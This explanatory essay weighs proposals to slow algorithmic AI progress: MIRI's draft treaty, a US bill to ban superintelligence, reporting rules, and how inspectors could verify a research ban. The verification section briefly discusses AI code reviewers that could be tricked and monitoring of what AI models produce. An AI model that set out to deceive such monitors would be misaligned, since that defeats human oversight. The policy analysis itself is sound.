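Limits on training compute weaken as algorithms improve, so a government that wants the limits to last may also try to slow algorithmic progress. Proposals range from asking companies to report large efficiency gains to criminalizing some research.

### What governments can already reach

American law covers very little research on AI algorithms. Published methods need no export licence, no agency can classify a company's privately funded work, secrecy orders apply only to patent applicants, and funding conditions apply only to those who take public money. Export rules do cover some unpublished technology that matters for AI, such as how to make advanced chips.

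A rule issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out models that anyone could download, and it did not restrict published training methods. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was repealing the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The rule would probably have become outdated anyway, since Anthropic now says that most of its 2026 models were trained with less compute than the rule's threshold.

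For now, companies' own secrecy is the main barrier to the spread of new AI algorithms, although competitors tend to catch up within months. Scher notes that the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to protect. Secrecy also doesn't stop the company that found a method from using it in its next training run.

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on the podcast *Honestly* that Biden administration officials had told him the government could classify the mathematics of AI, as it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. He said this was their answer when he objected that the mathematics was taught everywhere. He did not name the officials, so his account is hard to check. The administration's rule on model weights, issued a month later, does not suggest such a plan, since it did not cover published work. The comparison with physics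 is also inexact, because the government has generally left basic physics unclassified and relied on a nuclear statute that has no equivalent for AI.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. Its researchers think *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher and Barnett, who both worked on the draft, also wrote the studies of verification and compute discussed earlier, so much of the technical case for restricting AI research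 comes from people who already favour restrictions.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes an illegal run on undeclared chips impractical. But Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in eight months after one more year of research, and in under three months after two.

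Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress, and they expect little warning of the next such advance. They also worry that an approach unlike today's might need so few chips from the start that limits on chips would not stop it.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's checks. It names four kinds:

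- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or that someone designed to get round the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

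The treaty divides restricted research into two categories. *Controlled research* may go ahead, but the host country's government must monitor it and make it available to an international body for review. *Prohibited research* must stop, and governments may not support it in any way, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would assign the four kinds of restricted research to these categories, which Article VIII does not do. The division could also propose changes to the boundary between the categories and to the definition of restricted research.

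An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the final decision. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Each council member would have a veto, so either government could block an urgently needed restriction or prevent the removal of one that no longer served a purpose.

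Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting restricted results found by accident.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for these articles. The born secret doctrine and the Invention Secrecy Act are their precedents for secrecy, and the deemed export rules and the former treatment of encryption as a munition are their precedents for controls on know-how. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

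Some of these precedents give the treaty less support than it needs. Scher and colleagues write that the munitions rules kept private companies from developing and using encryption more widely until 1996, but academics published public-key cryptography in 1976, while those rules were in force. The center for Soviet scientists gave people with dangerous skills other work, but it did not try to stop a whole field from advancing.

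### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than MIRI's. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

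The provision that matters most for research lists six "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six, and would cover use inside a company. People who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution.

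The bill and the treaty would restrict different people. A professor who published a much cheaper way to train general-purpose AI could violate the treaty, but probably not the bill's ban on precursor systems, because a paper is not a system. The bill's pause on advanced development might still stop the professor's experiments, depending on how broadly officials interpret it. A company that ran an AI able to automate its research would violate the bill's ban even if the AI had not yet discovered anything.

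Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. This is a serious problem if the sponsors wanted only to prevent a future danger, but a smaller one if they also wanted to halt current work, as the pause suggests. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

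### Reporting, review and funding conditions

A government could learn about better algorithms without banning them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates many possible controls by how ready the technology is. It gives mandatory reports on what a model can do its highest rating, which means there is no technological obstacle.

A similar rule could require companies to tell a regulator in confidence whenever a new method reduced training compute by more than a set factor, say threefold. A company would report the size of the gain and the scale at which it was measured, but could keep the method secret. The regulator could then revise a compute threshold using companies' measurements instead of outside estimates, which vary widely. The rule would have to count gains together, since two methods that each reduced compute by a factor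 of 1.8 would individually fall below a threefold limit but jointly exceed it. The reports would also need good protection, because even without describing the methods, they would show foreign spies which companies had methods worth stealing.

Reporting would not slow anyone down. Officials would still need the power to act on what they learned, and a company could use its new method in the meantime.

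Inspectors inside companies could check such reports. Barnett and colleagues compare these inspectors to the compliance monitors that regulators place in financial firms, and think the idea needs significant work before anyone can use it. They give the same middling rating to defining and banning dangerous lines of algorithmic research. They give their highest rating to tracking key researchers, but that rating covers only the technology. A democratic government would also need a legal basis for tracking people who had done nothing wrong.

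Voluntary review, like the system cryptographers accepted in 1981, suits researchers who plan to publish. It would add little at companies that already keep their best methods secret, unless officials asked to see unpublished work or asked researchers to pause it, as the NSA reportedly did with cryptography in 2026. Funding conditions work well on universities but not on companies that do research without federal grants, such as Google, where the inventors of the Transformer mainly worked.

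### How inspectors could check a ban

In June 2026, Scher listed 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, without taking a position on which research to restrict. Five of them, including educating researchers about the rules, would build confidence without checking anything.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | Research leaves few physical traces |
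| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Inspectors see only declared work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks of training code for new methods, monitoring of what AI models are doing | Hidden chips escape |
| The spread of methods and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms, data and research-capable AI | Delays a covert project without revealing it |

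A declared laboratory could give fairly good evidence about the work it shows inspectors. An AI reviewer could read all its code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The laboratory could register its plans in advance and keep records for inspectors to compare with them later. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no restricted research was under way. Outside testers could look for a rise in a model's abilities that the declared work did not explain. Scher thinks such a rise would justify only further investigation, because nobody can reliably predict what a given change in training will do.

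None of this would rule out the laboratory's staff doing something else elsewhere. The AI reviewer is also a weak point, because someone might trick it, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had examined everything.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study required no more than roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could supply in about 18 hours. Under the draft treaty, anyone could legally own those chips without declaring them and use them for a training run of that size without reporting it. The experiment would be illegal only because of what the researcher was trying to learn, which an inspector can't determine from electricity use.

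Verification therefore depends largely on human sources and on detecting later use of a discovery. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. As a model for rewards, he cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A group that wanted to use its discovery in a large training run would probably need a big cluster of chips, most of which would be monitored. Inspectors at monitored clusters could check the training code against the treaty's list of approved techniques, but they would miss a group with enough hidden chips to train in secret.

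A ban could deter most researchers even if few were caught, because most people obey the law and investors would avoid the field. Scher informally expects that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative.

### Four hard examples

Article VIII of the treaty covers improvements that "dramatically reduce" compute, which would let progress continue in small steps. A training improvement that reduces the compute needed for any general-purpose model by 30% hardly sounds dramatic, but three such improvements together would cut it almost threefold, which is a full year of progress on the treaty's assumption. According to the treaty's notes, the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which would include a large part of ordinary machine-learning research.

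A hospital might want a cheaper model for reading X-rays. The treaty permits and even encourages this work if the saving comes from better-labelled images, but may restrict it if the saving comes from a general training method that the hospital tested on X-rays, because anyone could use that method to train a chatbot. The treaty allows special exemptions from its compute limits for medical technology, but an exemption for the hospital's training run would not settle whether its engineers could publish the method. Controlled status would probably suit this case, with a reviewer checking the method before publication.

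Safety research can also make AI models cheaper to develop. A method for tracing how a model reaches its answers might also show that much of the model is idle, so that developers could build the next one smaller and train it for less. Article VIII has no separate exemption for safety work. The Research Controls division could class the project as controlled, which would let it continue under supervision. The division would then have to decide whether other safety researchers could read the results, since anyone who read them to check the safety claim would also learn how to build the smaller model.

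In the last example, an AI system makes the discovery rather than a person. An engineer asks it to make a program run faster, and it proposes a general improvement in training. The treaty's reporting channel for accidental discoveries fits this case fairly well, provided the engineer recognises what the system has found. Scher's catalogue adds ways to prevent the discovery, including monitoring what AI models produce and allowing chips to run only approved models. The bill would intervene earlier still, by banning the system because it can do such research.

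Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for a world in which AI rarely did this research itself. In August 2025 they judged that existing AI did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing research on AI algorithms through its own reasoning. That judgement is out of date. Reason reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. A secret project with a capable model and enough chips may soon need few human experts, which would leave few employees who could report it.

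### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably complain that nobody has defined which research would be restricted. MIRI's draft leaves the decision to a future body, and Scher's study of verification sets the question aside. The bill's definition of a precursor includes any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. MIRI replies that a specialist body could answer researchers' questions and update the rules as the field changed. This would help with familiar kinds of work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the body might face thousands of questions a year, many about results that do not exist yet. A government could reduce the harm from vague rules by starting with reporting requirements and civil fines, and reserving prison for people who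 defied a specific order.

Restrictions would also concentrate power. Two governments would control which AI research the world could do, and existing companies might keep selling their current models while newcomers could not legally train a rival. Andreessen complained similarly in 2024 that officials expected a few large companies to run AI in close cooperation with the government. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could misuse their treaty, but think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it. It is a weaker argument for giving two governments permanent vetoes over research, since a treaty could be written to expire unless its members renewed it.

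The restrictions would also prevent some safety research, because researchers could not study models that nobody was allowed to build. MIRI replies that a long halt would give researchers time, and that they could use existing models in the meantime. Both sides expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in more capable systems, but they disagree about whether anyone could study those systems safely. MIRI thinks the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from, while people who favour continuing think researchers can learn enough from each generation of models to handle the next. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, objects that a ban would mean giving up medical and scientific advances. The treaty's exemptions for specialised tools would allow some of these advances, but not those that depend on better general-purpose models.

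Foreign competition is a much bigger problem for the bill than for the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Under the bill, the United States would pause first and use diplomacy and export controls to bring other countries along. Under the treaty, members would sanction countries that refused and, as a last resort, could use sabotage or military strikes against their AI facilities. These measures answer the objection about competition, but they carry a risk of war. The treaty also depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing that its proponents say neither government is ready to make yet.

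To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists, track their employment and place auditors in their workplaces. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use this surveillance for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated checks that involve a human only when they find a possible violation, and notes that whistleblower programs intrude on very few people. MIRI also argues that leaving the research unrestricted would lead to broader surveillance, because governments might eventually have to monitor everyone who owned an ordinary computer instead of perhaps tens of thousands of specialists. This argument holds only if the ban works. If enough small experiments escaped it, governments that were already monitoring researchers could end up monitoring everyone else too.
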